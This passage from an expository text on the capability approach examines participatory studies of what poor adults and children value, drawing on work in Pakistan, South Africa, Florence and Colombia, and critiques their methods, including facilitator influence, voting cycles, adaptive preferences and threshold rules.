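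A facilitator can also influence a ranking in less obvious ways. She decides which remark to follow up, how to summarise a long exchange, and when the group has reached agreement. Even when she encourages quieter women to speak, she chooses which ones. Alkire suggests that the ranking in Pari Hari might have resulted from a poor school, a charismatic religious organiser, leading suggestions from the facilitator, or one woman who dominated the rest. She also expects the ranking to change considerably over time.

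Alkire responds to these doubts by pointing to repetition. Other facilitators repeated the exercise in a number of communities in Pakistan, using different ways of asking and ranking, in projects that ranged from farming to health clinics. The particular benefits varied widely, but men and women, young and old, in towns and in the countryside, all named social and cultural benefits as well as material ones. This is good evidence for the general finding, since a single charismatic organiser or domineering villager could not have been present at every session. It is much weaker evidence for any single ranking, such as the equal ranking of prayer and health in Pari Hari. Repetition also would not remove a bias that all the sessions shared, such as the wish to please a funder.

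Alkire also thinks much depends on the staff's temperament. Development agencies hire people for their expertise, ambition and good ideas, then ask them to stand back while others decide. A good facilitator must be able to let a group reject her project in favor of one of its own. Alkire observes that agencies still reward people who get things done their own way, so she doesn't expect such facilitators to be common.

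### Crocker's seven grades of participation

Development agencies use the word "participation" for very different arrangements. Building on earlier classifications, Crocker distinguishes seven grades of participation by how much ordinary members contribute to a group's decisions. The last column gives an imagined example of each grade in a goat project.

| Grade | What ordinary members do | Example |
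|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Belong to the group but do not attend | A woman is a member but cannot leave her children to come to meetings |
| Passive | Listen to decisions that others have made, and perhaps ask questions | Officials announce which households will get goats |
| Consultative | Give opinions, which the people in charge may ignore | Members tell the funder that they would prefer chickens |
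| Petitionary | Make a request that the authorities must hear but need not grant | Members ask for a vet after several goats die |
| Implementing | Carry out a plan whose goals others have set, and choose the details | Members work out who will graze the goats on which day |
| Bargaining | Use whatever power they have to win concessions | Members refuse to join unless the loans become cheaper |
| Deliberative | Weigh proposals and reasons together, and agree on something that at least a majority can accept | Members and funder discuss whether the next grant should pay for goats or a well |

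People further down the table exercise more control over their lives. Crocker doesn't claim that they always get better results than people higher up. In some situations a petition or a hard bargain achieves more than a discussion, and may make a real discussion possible later.

The study in Pakistan involved more than one grade of participation. The women seem to have deliberated among themselves, since they compared the changes and ranked them by discussion. Their role in Oxfam's decisions was closer to consultation, because they supplied information and opinions but Oxfam, as the funder, decided. Crocker doubts that the women thought they had a right to be heard, although Oxfam may well have felt obliged to hear them.

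When people enter a decision also matters. In the book chapter of the same title, Crocker (2008) describes six points of entry that the development ethicist Denis Goulet distinguished: diagnosing the problem, listing solutions, choosing one, preparing to carry it out, correcting it along the way, and considering what to do next. Goulet thought people gain more the earlier they come in. Alkire's exercise brought the women in towards the end, when the goats, classes and roses were already in place. They may have helped to choose these projects at the start, but the study concerned the projects' results. Crocker accepts that timing is important but denies that it determines the quality of participation, since people can be passive or active at almost any stage.

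### Language, likeness and the final decision

Crocker admires the study but thinks more deliberation would have improved it. His main complaint is that Oxfam alone decided whether to continue each project. He argues that Oxfam and the communities, perhaps with the facilitators, could and arguably should have discussed this together.

Oxfam had some reason to make the decision itself. Its money was limited, and each group had an interest in its own project. Villages that had never received a grant were not represented at any of these meetings. But Crocker's preferred model deals with part of this problem. Local groups discuss their own affairs while higher bodies coordinate and support them, as in the participatory budgeting of Porto Alegre in Brazil, the reformed village councils of Kerala, and Chicago's neighbourhood school and police associations. In the full version of the model, the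 local groups send elected representatives to the higher bodies. Delegates from several villages could then decide together how to divide a sum of money. This would take a lot of organising for three small projects, but a charity with dozens of them in one country might manage it.

Another criticism is that the facilitators could not follow the women's language. The participatory approach was meant to include using the local language, but the facilitators spoke Urdu, which only some of the women knew. When the facilitators returned with their reports, the women answered in another language. This made it hard to discuss what to do next, when the women had most reason to want that discussion. Crocker allows that the women may have used their own language deliberately, to keep control of the conversation, but he asks whether someone should still have chosen facilitators who could follow it.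 The mismatch also gives extra influence to whoever can translate, and she may not be typical of the group.

The groups were also unusually easy to work with. Their members were all women, were alike in other ways too, and seem to have disagreed little. Including men or members of different castes would have made agreement harder, so the study is a weak test of whether the procedure works in a divided community. Separate groups do have an advantage, however, because women in mixed meetings might have agreed with their husbands and kept their own rankings to themselves. In the chapter, Crocker summarises research by the economist Bina Agarwal on why women take little part in mixed groups. Women are by custom expected to be shy and soft-spoken, housework leaves them little time, and men are used to being in charge.

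Facilitators of mixed groups can reserve seats for women, let people who have not yet spoken go first, or brief less educated members in advance. Crocker thinks such arrangements can work even among unequal people if they are willing to listen to one another. Where the powerful are hostile, he would also accept political pressure and public shaming, as long as people have tried discussion first and the response is proportionate to the obstacle. A facilitator who visits for only an afternoon cannot organise this kind of pressure.

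The procedure also has no rule for disagreement, which can be a problem even in a friendly group. Suppose three women rank health, savings and unity:

- Amina puts health first, savings second and unity third.
- Bilqis puts savings first, unity second and health third.
- Parveen puts unity first, health second and savings third.

Two of the three women prefer health to savings, two prefer savings to unity, and two prefer unity to health. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem economists have long known about. If the facilitator first asks the women to choose between health and savings, health wins and then loses to unity. If she starts with savings and unity, savings wins and then loses to health. The order of her questions can therefore determine the result, perhaps without her realising it. Discussion may remove the cycle if someone changes her mind, but a facilitator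 needs to know what to do if nobody does.

Alkire acknowledges this gap in passages that Crocker quotes, where she says that her method leaves many issues about decisions "unresolved". It does not cover in depth how to combine information about capabilities to reach a decision, or what to do when people contest a choice. She also worries that some kinds of participation could split a community or require a woman to act against her conscience. In her later chapter, she adds that open discussion may do serious harm where people settle disputes by violence or treat dissent as disloyalty.

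Her position in that chapter on who should decide is close to Crocker's. She argues that people can meet, weigh the alternatives and reach a clear view, and the World Bank or a government can then ignore them. As long as the authority of such discussions remains vague, the institution keeps the real power. She wants the outcome to bind the institution, with a public procedure for cases where someone challenges it or sets it aside. The Oxfam study fell short of this standard, since nothing obliged Oxfam to follow the women's rankings or to explain why it had not.

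The treatment of minorities would matter more if the group's decision were binding. Suppose a group votes to take out a loan at interest, and one member believes that her religion forbids it. If the group is only advising a funder, she can go along with the others and lose little. If its vote is final and all the members share the debt, she has to leave or act against her beliefs. She may also find it hard to object in front of women she will see every day, and a facilitator would be more likely to hear her objection by speaking to her alone.

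## Individual interviews with open and closed questions: Clark's study in South Africa

In March 1998 the development scholar David Clark and two teams of interviewers individually asked 157 people in two poor South African communities what makes a good life. In *Visions of Development* (2002), Clark aimed to base a list of valuable capabilities directly on the values and experiences of poor people, an approach he calls "empirical philosophy". Alkire's groups in Pakistan had judged projects they already knew, but Clark's respondents could name anything, whether or not it had changed recently.

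### Two unlike places

Wallacedene is a township about 30 kilometres from the centre of Cape Town. Most of its residents were black African migrants who had come to the city with their families to look for work. Murraysburg is a small, isolated village where three provinces meet. Most people there were coloured, an official South African category mainly for people of mixed descent. Unemployment was high, and those with jobs worked mostly as domestic servants, farm hands, contractors or municipal workers.

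Clark (2005) explains in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being* that he wanted to compare places that differed in culture, race and occupation. If migrants in a city and villagers in the interior value the same things, local custom is unlikely to be the reason. Clark (2003) reports in *Concepts and Perceptions of Human Well-being* that most people in the two places shared a vision of development that did not fundamentally conflict with the capabilities Nussbaum and Sen propose. However, both communities were poor and had the same national government, which had come to power four years earlier promising houses, water and jobs. Those promises could have produced some of the agreement.

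Clark preferred long individual interviews to quick surveys, in which an enumerator reads out closed questions and ticks boxes, and to research with small groups, where he thought power relations affected what people said. In a village with few employers, for example, a domestic servant might not complain about her wages in front of her employer's relatives. She can speak more freely at home to a trained interviewer, but she doesn't hear other people's reasons, so she has less occasion to change her mind than the women in Alkire's groups had. People may also give misleading answers in private. Clark recognises that they may hide embarrassing preferences, say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, or answer in the hope of getting something from the government.

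### From open questions to ratings

The interview began with an open question, "Think about the things that make a good life." The interviewer added that these could be things the respondent already had or things she needed, wanted or desired. The interviewer then named items such as education and employment, and asked whether the respondent valued each one and why. Finally, the respondent rated a list of goods, services and capabilities as essential, valuable, unimportant or undesirable.

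Clark asked the open question first so that his own list would not influence the answers. A respondent who has just heard the word "education" is more likely to mention schools. In the closed questions that followed, everyone judged the same items, so the researcher could look for consensus, and a person who had forgotten to mention her friends had a chance to say that they matter.

Clark also compared the two sets of answers to look for inconsistencies, which might be a sign of adaptive preferences. This check is limited because an apparent inconsistency can have other causes. If a man does not mention schooling when he speaks freely but later rates it as essential, he may have given up hope of it, but he may equally have forgotten it, taken it for granted, or agreed with the interviewer out of politeness. If he names electricity himself and then rates it as unimportant, however, he has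 contradicted himself, and an interviewer could ask him to explain.

Clark found little evidence that people's judgements were distorted. He thinks the struggle against apartheid had given most South Africans clear views about what they valued, and he points to similar findings from other studies in southern Africa. This explanation is plausible for voting rights and public services, which people had spent years demanding, but less convincing for matters that played a smaller part in the struggle, such as how much housework a wife should expect to do.

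Robeyns raised a more basic objection in her 2003 review of *Visions of Development*. Clark's respondents answered the open question by talking about jobs, housing, education and income, and said less about functionings such as being healthy. This did not surprise her, because she thought a question about the "things" that make a good life was a question about the commodities people need to reach one. Someone who wants to be healthy and safe might reasonably answer "a house". Robeyns suggested that focus groups or in-depth interviews might have worked better.

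Her objection is a good reason not to read the answers to the open question as a ranking of capabilities. It applies less to the later questions, in which the interviewers asked people why they valued particular items, because a person who explains why she wants a house has to talk about what it would let her do or be.

### Reasons for valuing ordinary things

Some of the reasons people gave fit easily among Sen's own examples of functionings, which are mostly physical and social. Others concern pleasure, excitement, rest or status. The table divides the reasons into these two groups, although some could go in either column.

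| Item | Reasons close to Sen's examples | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola and other soft drinks | Quenching thirst; having a clean drink | Enjoyment; loyalty to the brand; being fashionable |
| Clothes | Protection from the weather; looking presentable in public | Attracting the opposite sex; fashion; status |
| Good housing | Shelter; safety; health; self-respect | Privacy; peace of mind; pride; status |
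| Television and cinema | Learning; spending time with family and friends | Relaxing; escaping from reality; avoiding boredom |
| Playing sport | Fitness; skills; social life | Pleasure; winning; prestige |
| Watching sport | Social gatherings; learning the rules and tactics | Excitement; supporting the local team; gambling |

People rated enjoyment well above any other reason for drinking Coca-Cola. Several liked the fizz, and one or two liked the colour or the design on the can. Many called it a healthy, clean drink, and one person took it for migraines. A few did not value it at all because they thought it unhealthy or addictive, or because it gave them wind. Clark could not tell whether those who valued it knew that it might harm them, because the interviewers asked each person either why they valued the drink or why they did not. Asking everybody for reasons on both sides would have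 settled this.

Clark visited several shacks that had a colour television or a hi-fi but little decent furniture. People in the township particularly valued television because it helped them relax and forget their worries. Some said it took them away from reality. Qizilbash, who later worked with Clark, suggested to him that choosing to escape could sometimes be a symptom of poverty. If so, a person may want television partly because the rest of her life is bad, and she might want it less if her life improved.

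A surprising number of people said they valued television because it was educational. Clark suspects that most people care more about relaxation, since they spend more time on films, sport and soap operas than on the news. Perhaps some respondents gave the more respectable answer. The interviewers could have checked by asking respondents which programmes they had watched that week.

The reasons also helped distinguish people who did not want an opportunity from people who did not have it. Some respondents had no interest in playing sport. Others said they were too old, tired or ill, and some complained that there was nowhere to play. A table of who plays football would record all of them as non-players, but only those with no interest could have played if they had wanted to.

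Clark also asked people to compare Sen's bicycle with a car. Nearly everybody preferred the car. Most ranked travelling further, faster and more efficiently as the most important reason, though several thought a car would also bring them status. One teenage boy said that cars "look better".

Some of Clark's account of these goods comes from outside the interviews. He includes the feeling of being "transported" to the West among the benefits of Coca-Cola, but takes this from the economist Peter Nolan's description of families drinking it on the street in Tianjin, China. He also lists team spirit as a benefit of sport, though he admits that he forgot to ask about it. Most respondents would probably have agreed that it was valuable, as he says, but this is his guess.

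### Pleasure and material goods

Clark concludes that the capability approach should include a larger place for mental states and a fuller account of the material goods people need. He thinks Sen separates commodities, functionings and utility too sharply.

Clark's best example about mental states extends the bicycle illustration. Clark may enjoy cycling through Cambridge in his free time, while a migrant labourer who has to cycle a long way to work every day may hate it. Both men can get about, so a researcher who recorded only their mobility would miss an important difference between their lives.

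This is a good reason to include enjoyment in a list of capabilities, but Sen's theory already allows it. Clark himself notes that Sen calls being happy a "momentous functioning" and also mentions excitement and stimulation. It is still fair to complain that Sen rarely uses these functionings in his examples. Adding enjoyment to the list also does not make satisfaction the measure of how well a person is doing overall. The cheerful disabled man in Sen's thought experiment would do well on enjoyment but still badly on mobility.

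Clark's own table would be awkward to use as a measure because it lists pleasure separately for each of eight kinds of product or activity, from soft drinks to advertising. He defends this by arguing that the pleasure of an activity adds something to a person's life beyond the activity itself. That may be right, but anyone who added up the entries would unintentionally give pleasure a very large weight. A single heading for enjoyment would be enough.

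The argument about material goods is weaker. A woman may value Coca-Cola, but this doesn't show that drinking it is a capability that belongs on a list. If an interviewer asks what she likes about it, she may mention refreshment, enjoyment and an excuse to sit with friends. Other drinks can supply these functionings too, so she would lose very little if the local shop replaced Coca-Cola with another brand.

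Goods without substitutes are a harder case. Clark suggests that some of them may have value in themselves, and he put the question to Isaac Dokter, a community leader in Murraysburg. Dokter insisted that water was valuable "in its own right because nothing can or will happen without it". But this is a reason to value water for what it makes possible, as an indispensable means. Clark concedes that many of the arguments people give for valuing basic resources in themselves are of this kind. The distinction may not matter much in practice. Whether or not water is valuable in itself, a poverty survey can include a question about taps because a household without water will lack many capabilities.

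Most respondents valued sport partly for the prestige it could bring. Sen's approach lets people value prestige, but a government cannot give everyone high status, because one person's high status depends on others having less. Several respondents wanted clothes for a more modest reason, to dress properly for church, which a whole congregation can do at once.

Respondents also described things that were both good and bad. They drank beer to calm their nerves and forget their problems, and many said that alcohol damaged families and led to violence. Clark proposes giving harmful functionings a negative weight, so that a person's well-being is what remains after subtracting them. Respondents' reasons show which effects to subtract, but not how much weight to give each one.

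### The *Essentials of Life* survey

Clark and the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash used the same design on a larger scale in June and July 2001. *Core Poverty, Vagueness and Adaptation* (Clark and Qizilbash, 2007) explains that the study aimed to find out which needs or capabilities ordinary South Africans considered basic, and where they drew the line between poor and non-poor. Of the 941 adults in the sample, 568 lived in Kwanonqaba, a township beside Mossel Bay, 313 in Murraysburg or on the surrounding farms, and 60 in Khubus, a village on the Namibian border with about 800 people, most of them descended from the Nama.

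Interviewers visited every second, third or fourth household, depending on the place. They used a table to choose one adult from each household so that the sample would match the local population by age and sex. They did not accept substitutes. Qizilbash and Clark (2002), in *Poverty, Vulnerability and Vagueness*, report that 130 of the chosen people were unavailable and only 25 refused. The survey excluded anyone under 18, partly because local researchers doubted that children could think beyond their own situation.

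The 1998 question had been about a good life, but the new opening question was about the most basic aspects of life, the bare essentials without which a person could not cope. Interviewers avoided the word "poverty" because some people might find it insulting. Clark and Qizilbash contrast their question with one in a 1993 national survey, which asked what the government could do to help the household most. They thought that question encouraged people to give a wish list and leave out needs they had already met.

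Interviewers pressed each respondent to name four essentials. The respondent scored each one out of ten and said how much of it a person needed to "get by" and to "live well". The interviewer then read out twenty items and asked whether each was necessary to get by. The researchers sorted the open-ended answers into thirty categories and ranked them by number of mentions. The table compares some of these ranks with the answers to the closed questions.

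| Item | Rank among the free answers | Share who called it necessary when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1 | 96.7% |
| Water | 3 | 96.9% |
| Jobs | 4 | 96.3% |
| Money or economic resources | 5 | 93.6% |
| Clothing | 6 | 94.1% |
| Education | 7 | 96.1% |
| Health | 8 | 96.2% |
| Safety | 10 | 95.6% |
| Family and friends | 12 | 94.4% |
| Leisure | 15 | 86.8% |
| Religion | 16 | 96.0% |
| Happiness | 20 | 94.0% |
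| Freedom | 23 | 95.6% |
| Respect | 24 | 95.5% |

Food came second among the answers to the open question. Well over 400 people mentioned each of the top five categories, but only a handful mentioned freedom or respect. When the interviewers asked about freedom and respect directly, more than 95 per cent of those who answered called them necessary, a larger share than for money or clothing. Much of this difference is due to the limit of four answers to the open question, since a person who named housing, food, water and work could not also name freedom.

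The answers to the closed questions are also hard to use because they differ so little between items. Support for the twenty items ranged only from 87 to 97 per cent, and the average marks from 8.2 to 9.4 out of ten. Respondents could agree that every item was necessary without having to choose between them. If the interviewers had given each person ten tokens to divide among the items, they would have learned more about priorities.

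The survey does not settle Robeyns's objection to the word "things". People asked about "aspects of life" still named mostly material goods, but the question was about bare essentials, which also points people towards food and shelter. The two published accounts also differ over the wording. In a reminder that respondents could name what people have or need, the 2002 report has "things" where the later paper has "aspects of life".

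### The 95 per cent rule

Clark and Qizilbash used the answers to identify what they call the core poor, the people who count as poor on any reasonable understanding of the word. They start by observing that "poor" is vague. Giving a poor woman one penny does not stop her being poor, and neither does the next penny, yet after enough pennies she is no longer poor. There is no exact point at which she stops being poor. People can also disagree about which dimensions belong to poverty.

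Qizilbash's solution is to look for cases where these disagreements make no difference. A dimension is "core" if it belongs to every reasonable account of poverty. A person is core poor if she is definitely poor in at least one core dimension, even if she does well in all the others. If nutrition is a core dimension, a starving man with a good house is core poor.

Clark and Qizilbash treated near-unanimity among respondents as evidence that a dimension was core. Complete unanimity would have been the purest test, but no item reached even 99 per cent. Eighteen of the twenty items passed at 90 per cent, and twelve passed at 95 per cent: survival, nutrition, clean water, housing, health, health care, safety, education, jobs, religion, freedom, and self-worth and respect. They chose 95 per cent because it was the only one of these round figures that separated the items into two groups.

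They admit that this is somewhat arbitrary and that the results are not robust. For example, they rounded percentages to the nearest whole number, so an item needed 94.5 per cent to pass, and family and friends got 94.4. One more person saying yes would have made it a core dimension. The treatment of missing answers made a bigger difference. In their 2002 report, Qizilbash and Clark also applied the rule to everybody interviewed, including people who had not answered the question, and only six dimensions passed: employment, health, water, education, housing and freedom.

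The results also differed by place. When Clark and Qizilbash required 100 per cent agreement after rounding, six items passed in Murraysburg, eleven in Khubus and none in Kwanonqaba. Only clean water, nutrition and religion passed in both Murraysburg and Khubus. Unanimity is easier to reach among 60 villagers than among 568 people in a township of migrants from many parts of the country, so the villagers did not necessarily hold stronger views.

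The researchers used a similar rule to decide who was definitely poor in each dimension. They ignored any level that fewer than 5 per cent of respondents thought was enough to get by, and classed anyone below the lowest remaining level as definitely poor. For schooling, 2 per cent thought a person could get by with none and 6 per cent thought one to three years were enough, so only people with no schooling were definitely poor in education. By the same rule, people without any job were definitely poor in employment.

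These standards produced a high estimate of poverty, even though they sound strict. In 1993 nobody was working in 29.5 per cent of South African households, so at least that share would count as core poor. The economist Stephan Klasen had classed 25.4 per cent of households as the most deprived in the same year. The comparison depends heavily on the employment rule, under which a household of comfortable pensioners would also count as core poor. Respondents had said that a person needs work to get by, but they may not have been thinking of retired people.

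### Whether people in shacks set lower standards

Clark and Qizilbash also checked whether people who had less set lower standards. The clearest sign of this was in housing. Of the 238 respondents who lived in shacks, 67 per cent thought a shack was enough to get by, compared with 26 per cent of the 643 who lived in houses or flats. The shack dwellers may have lowered their expectations to fit their circumstances. But the question was only about getting by, and they may have known from experience that a shack is enough for that.

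The pattern was weaker for health and education. Of the 474 people who had received no health care during their last serious illness, 88 per cent still thought a person needed at least a clinic or public hospital. Among the 92 who had never been to school, 11 per cent thought a person could get by without qualifications, while 42 per cent thought the minimum was matric, the examination at the end of secondary school.

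Clark and Qizilbash call the evidence mixed. They did not know how long people had lived in their present conditions, so they could not separate those who had been deprived for years, and might have grown used to it, from those who had recently become poor.

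## Asking children which opportunities matter

Clark and Qizilbash interviewed only adults. In *Children Conceptualizing their Capabilities*, Biggeri, Libanora and colleagues (2006) argue that children can also say which capabilities matter to them. In May 2004 they interviewed 104 children aged 11 to 17 in Florence about the opportunities every child should have. They designed the questions to help each child separate her own life from the lives of children in general.

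### The delegates in Florence

The children had come for the first Children's World Congress on Child Labour, which the Global March Against Child Labour, an international campaign, organised with other associations. The official total of 134 child delegates included 29 from two Italian school classes that had won a competition. The other 105 had been elected or selected in their own countries, and the researchers interviewed 104 of them. Of those interviewed, 61 were girls, 68 were 15 or older, 55 came from developing countries, and 59 had worked at some time.

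The delegates were all involved in the campaign to end child labour and get every child into school, and many had left work for a rehabilitation centre or a training course. Biggeri and colleagues accept that the delegates did not represent the world's children, but argue that their experience as workers and activists made them unusually good judges of what a child needs. Both points seem right. The delegates had thought hard about childhood, but they had done much of that thinking within a campaign that had its own positions on what children need.

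In their closing declaration, the delegates complained that Italy had refused visas to several children as security risks, and that these children came from the regions where child labour was most common. No child under 11 took part in the survey.

Ten doctoral students carried out the interviews after a one-day workshop on the capability approach and on how to interview children. The researchers had tested the questionnaire in Italy and Nepal and changed it after seeing how children reacted. It was available in five languages and took 25 to 45 minutes. Some children needed help from an interpreter or the adult who had travelled with them, which may have made them more careful about what they said. For example, a girl might not want to say that lessons bored her if her interpreter works for the charity that taught her to read.

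### From an open question to a choice of three

The main part of the interview began with an open question: "What are the most important opportunities a child should have during her/his life?" Children could give as many answers as they liked. Because the question concerned opportunities, it largely avoided Robeyns's objection to Clark's word "things".

The interviewer then went through a list of opportunities one at a time. For each, she asked how important it had been in the child's own life and then how important it was for children during their lives. The possible answers were unimportant, of little importance, important and very important. At the end, the child chose the three most important opportunities from everything they had discussed.

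Biggeri and colleagues asked about "my life" separately from "children in general" because they were worried about adaptive preferences. For example, a girl who left school at eight to weave carpets may truthfully say that education has hardly mattered in her life, because she had so little of it. We can learn almost nothing from that answer about whether children should go to school. But after answering about her own life, she can put it aside and consider what other children need.

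Asking children about children in general, as well as about themselves, is sensible, but it can't remove every adaptive preference. A girl who has learned that girls should stay at home may apply the rule to all girls as readily as to herself. The two questions also came so close together that a tired child might have repeated her first answer. Comparing the two sets of answers would have shown how often children gave different answers, but the article tabulates only those about children in general.

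The table gives the results as percentages of the 104 delegates. The ratings are for children in general.

| Opportunity | Named it freely | Rated it very important | Rated it important or very important | Put it in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 89.4 | 92.3 | 98.1 | 73.1 |
| Love and care | 48.1 | 83.7 | 97.1 | 51.9 |
| Leisure activities | 34.6 | 71.2 | 98.1 | 24.0 |
| Life and physical health | 29.8 | 76.0 | 97.1 | 34.6 |
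| Bodily integrity and safety | 17.3 | 73.1 | 93.3 | 5.8 |
| Participation and information | 13.5 | 81.7 | 98.1 | 18.3 |
| Shelter and environment | 13.5 | 68.3 | 95.2 | 13.5 |
| Respect | 12.5 | 79.8 | 95.2 | 11.5 |
| Freedom from exploitation | 11.5 | 87.5 | 99.0 | 25.0 |
| Time autonomy | 11.5 | 68.3 | 95.2 | 9.6 |
| Social relations | 8.7 | 41.3 | 92.3 | 3.8 |
| Mental well-being | 5.8 | 82.7 | 97.1 | 9.6 |
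| Religion and identity | 3.8 | 32.7 | 81.7 | 2.9 |
| Mobility | 3.8 | 52.9 | 88.5 | 0.0 |

Children's answers about mobility depended heavily on how the question was asked. Only four children thought of it themselves, yet 88.5 per cent called it important when the interviewer raised it, and nobody put it in the top three. These answers are consistent, because a teenager can sincerely think that children should be able to get about, not think of it when asked an open question, and still consider school, a loving family and good health more important.

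As in Clark and Qizilbash's survey, nearly everybody approved of almost every opportunity. The share who chose "very important" is more informative because it ranges from 33 per cent for religion and identity to 92 per cent for education.

The occasion probably explains part of education's large lead. The organisers were campaigning for universal schooling, and the researchers interviewed the delegates between meetings on the subject. But the delegates did not simply repeat the theme of the congress. When asked the open question, only 12 named freedom from exploitation, perhaps because protection from something does not sound like an opportunity, while 50 named love and care, which had much less to do with the campaign. Of the two leading answers, love and care is therefore the more persuasive result.

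### Fourteen categories and a lenient test

Mario Biggeri had drawn up the 14 headings in the table before the congress, using a four-step version of Robeyns's criteria. He relied on Nussbaum's list, Robeyns's list for gender inequality, and writing about children, mostly from the United Nations agencies UNICEF and UNESCO. He also linked each heading to articles of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

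Twelve of the headings correspond closely to items in Robeyns's list. Robeyns wanted to know whether women could find work and look after others, so her list included paid work and unpaid care. Biggeri replaced these items with love and care and freedom from exploitation, which makes sense because children need other people to look after them and protection from some kinds of work.

Interviewers had the 14 headings in front of them during the open question but did not read them out. If a child's answer matched a heading, they ticked that heading. If it did not match, or the interviewers were unsure, they wrote the answer down as a new item and included it in the questions that followed.

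About 20 children, a fifth of the total, gave answers that the interviewers could not place under the 14 existing headings. These answers suggested at least four new categories, but the researchers absorbed all four into the existing headings during the analysis. They put national identity, for example, under religion and identity. Each of these decisions may have been reasonable, but a stateless child can be free to worship while a citizen is forbidden to, so the merged heading covers two different problems. The study therefore ended with the same 14 headings it began with, despite the children's additions.

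Biggeri and colleagues counted an opportunity as relevant if at least one child named it without prompting and a majority rated it important or very important for children. To their credit, they set this rule before they saw the answers, but both parts of it are easy to satisfy.

This part of the test becomes easier to pass as researchers interview more children, which should not happen in a test of whether something matters to them. Suppose that only 2 in every 100 children of this kind would think of some opportunity. If the children answer independently, the chance that all 104 fail to name it is 0.98^104, or about 0.12, so the opportunity has about an 88 per cent chance of passing. With 20 children the chance would be only 33 per cent, and with the 941 adults in Clark and Qizilbash's sample the opportunity would be practically certain to pass.

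Accepting any opportunity that even one child names protects minorities. If the only delegate who used a wheelchair had been the only one to name mobility, a stricter test would have dropped it because few of the others shared her problem. The rule relies on the majority's rating to then remove items that do not belong. In Florence the rating removed nothing, since even the lowest-rated heading had the support of 82 per cent.

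At least four children named each heading, but a slightly stricter rule would have produced a different list. If the researchers had required one child in ten to name an item, social relations, mental well-being, religion and identity, and mobility would have failed. If they had required a majority to call it very important, religion and identity would have failed, and so would social relations. The survey is good evidence that these children recognised and approved of all 14 headings, but much weaker evidence that children would have produced this list themselves.

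### Agreement on the items but not on their order

Biggeri and colleagues compared the answers by age, sex, country and work history. Every group named every heading, except that no child under 15 mentioned mobility. At least three-quarters of each group rated each heading important or very important. The researchers cautiously conclude that the delegates shared a common view of the core capabilities, whatever their background.

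They also describe the differences between the groups' top threes as small, but the difference for leisure seems too large to call small. Of the 55 delegates from developing countries, 21 put leisure in their top three (38.2 per cent), compared with 4 of the 49 from developed countries (8.2 per cent). The two groups were much closer on the open question, at 38.2 and 30.6 per cent, and 98 per cent of each group rated leisure important. The gap appeared when the children had to choose only three items. Delegates from richer countries may have left leisure out because they had plenty of it and did not expect to lose it, while those from poorer countries may have known what a childhood without play was like.

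Other gaps are also large, although the numbers behind them are small:

| Opportunity in the top three | Groups compared | Share of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure activities | Developing countries / developed countries | 38.2% / 8.2% |
| Mental well-being | Developing countries / developed countries | 1.8% / 18.4% |
| Participation and information | Aged 15–17 / aged 11–14 | 23.5% / 8.3% |
| Shelter and environment | Boys / girls | 23.3% / 6.6% |
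| Freedom from exploitation | Had never worked / had worked | 35.6% / 16.9% |

The last row is surprising, because one would expect former child workers to care most about exploitation. They chose education more often than the others did (78 per cent against 67), so perhaps they saw school as the way out of work. The gap could also be due to chance. The researchers made 56 comparisons (14 headings across four pairs of groups), and chance alone should produce two or three gaps of about this size. The gap for leisure is too large to attribute to chance.

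Leisure came fifth when all 104 answers were pooled, but delegates from developing countries ranked it third, above health. The pooled ranking describes neither these delegates nor the others well, and a ministry that relied on it might give leisure a modest budget everywhere.

### Age, paid work and a separate list for children

On the last day of the congress, Biggeri and colleagues asked eight delegates from Nepal, India and Pakistan to discuss and agree on how important each opportunity is at four stages, from birth to 17, and how much say a child should have over it at each stage. The delegates were between 13 and 16, and all but one had been child labourers.

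The group thought mobility mattered little up to the age of 10, somewhat from 11 to 14, and a great deal from 15. They thought control over one's own time also became more important with age. They gave children under six no say over religion, time or movement, and little over anything else except leisure. These judgements fit the survey, in which only older delegates had named mobility. However, they are teenagers' opinions about much younger children, and the group included no seven- or eight-year-olds.

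One girl then proposed adding paid work. Some of the others disliked the idea, and the group gave it a little importance for those aged 15 to 17 and none for anyone younger. Nobody had named work in answer to the survey's open question. Biggeri and colleagues take this as a sign that children from other backgrounds would not have named it either, but the children surveyed were delegates to a congress against child labour, so their answers are poor evidence on that point. A 15-year-old whose wages feed her family, and who has never joined a campaign, might well answer differently. Even in Florence, some of the children said in the discussion and in longer interviews that a child's work can matter when a household is in need.

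Paid work is the simplest example of why children might need their own list. Nussbaum's and Robeyns's lists both include it as something adults should be able to do, but for a young child it is valuable not to have to work.

Biggeri and colleagues also point out that a child's opportunities depend on other people's decisions. A girl can attend a free school in the next street only if her parents let her. A list for children therefore has to include the care they receive as well as what they can do for themselves. Nussbaum leaves adults free to turn down a chance to study, but most people think parents should send a seven-year-old to school even if she doesn't want to go. It therefore seems right to measure some functionings directly for young children, such as whether they are learning to read.

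Timing is another reason, because a child who is badly nourished at two may never fully recover, while a woman who misses a year of leisure can rest the following year. The Florence researchers quote Sen's related point that adults' capabilities depend heavily on their experience as children.

These findings do not require an entirely separate list for children. The economist Maria Laura Di Tommaso had already studied children's well-being using seven of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, and most of the Florence headings would suit adults too. The Florence survey cannot show that children value different things from adults, because nobody asked adults the same questions. The focus group's answers suggest that children and adults could share most headings, with the importance of each heading, and who decides about it, changing with age.

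### Notebooks, walks and photographs in Colombia

The delegates in Florence were far from home and talked about childhood in general. In early 2012, García, Ritterbusch and colleagues went to the places where poor children lived and asked them what they needed there. They were designing a UNICEF-funded index of child poverty, described in *Análisis de la pobreza multidimensional en niños, niñas y adolescentes en Colombia* (2014), and wanted children to help decide what it should include.

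The study involved 80 children, 20 in each of four places: a poor neighbourhood of Bogotá, the city of Quibdó near the Pacific coast, the indigenous community of Macedonia in the Amazon, and a rural settlement near the northern town of Lorica. Community leaders chose the participants. Half were aged 7 to 12 and half 13 to 17. The youngest were younger than any child in the Florence survey.

The researchers first gave each child a notebook to fill with drawings and writing about her neighbourhood, life and hopes. The children then took the researchers on a walk through places they liked, feared or thought important, and explained why. Finally, the researchers held 32 focus groups of about five children each, mainly about happiness and need. Younger children discussed their past, present and expected future needs, while teenagers made a tree-shaped collage with their needs as its parts. The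 researchers introduced the dimensions used in existing poverty measures only in separate groups, with photographs for the younger children and written definitions for the teenagers.

The children confirmed that education, nutrition, health, housing, water and information were important. They also brought up four subjects that the existing measures left out: safety, geographical isolation, affection, and free time, including how they spent it and who looked after them during it.

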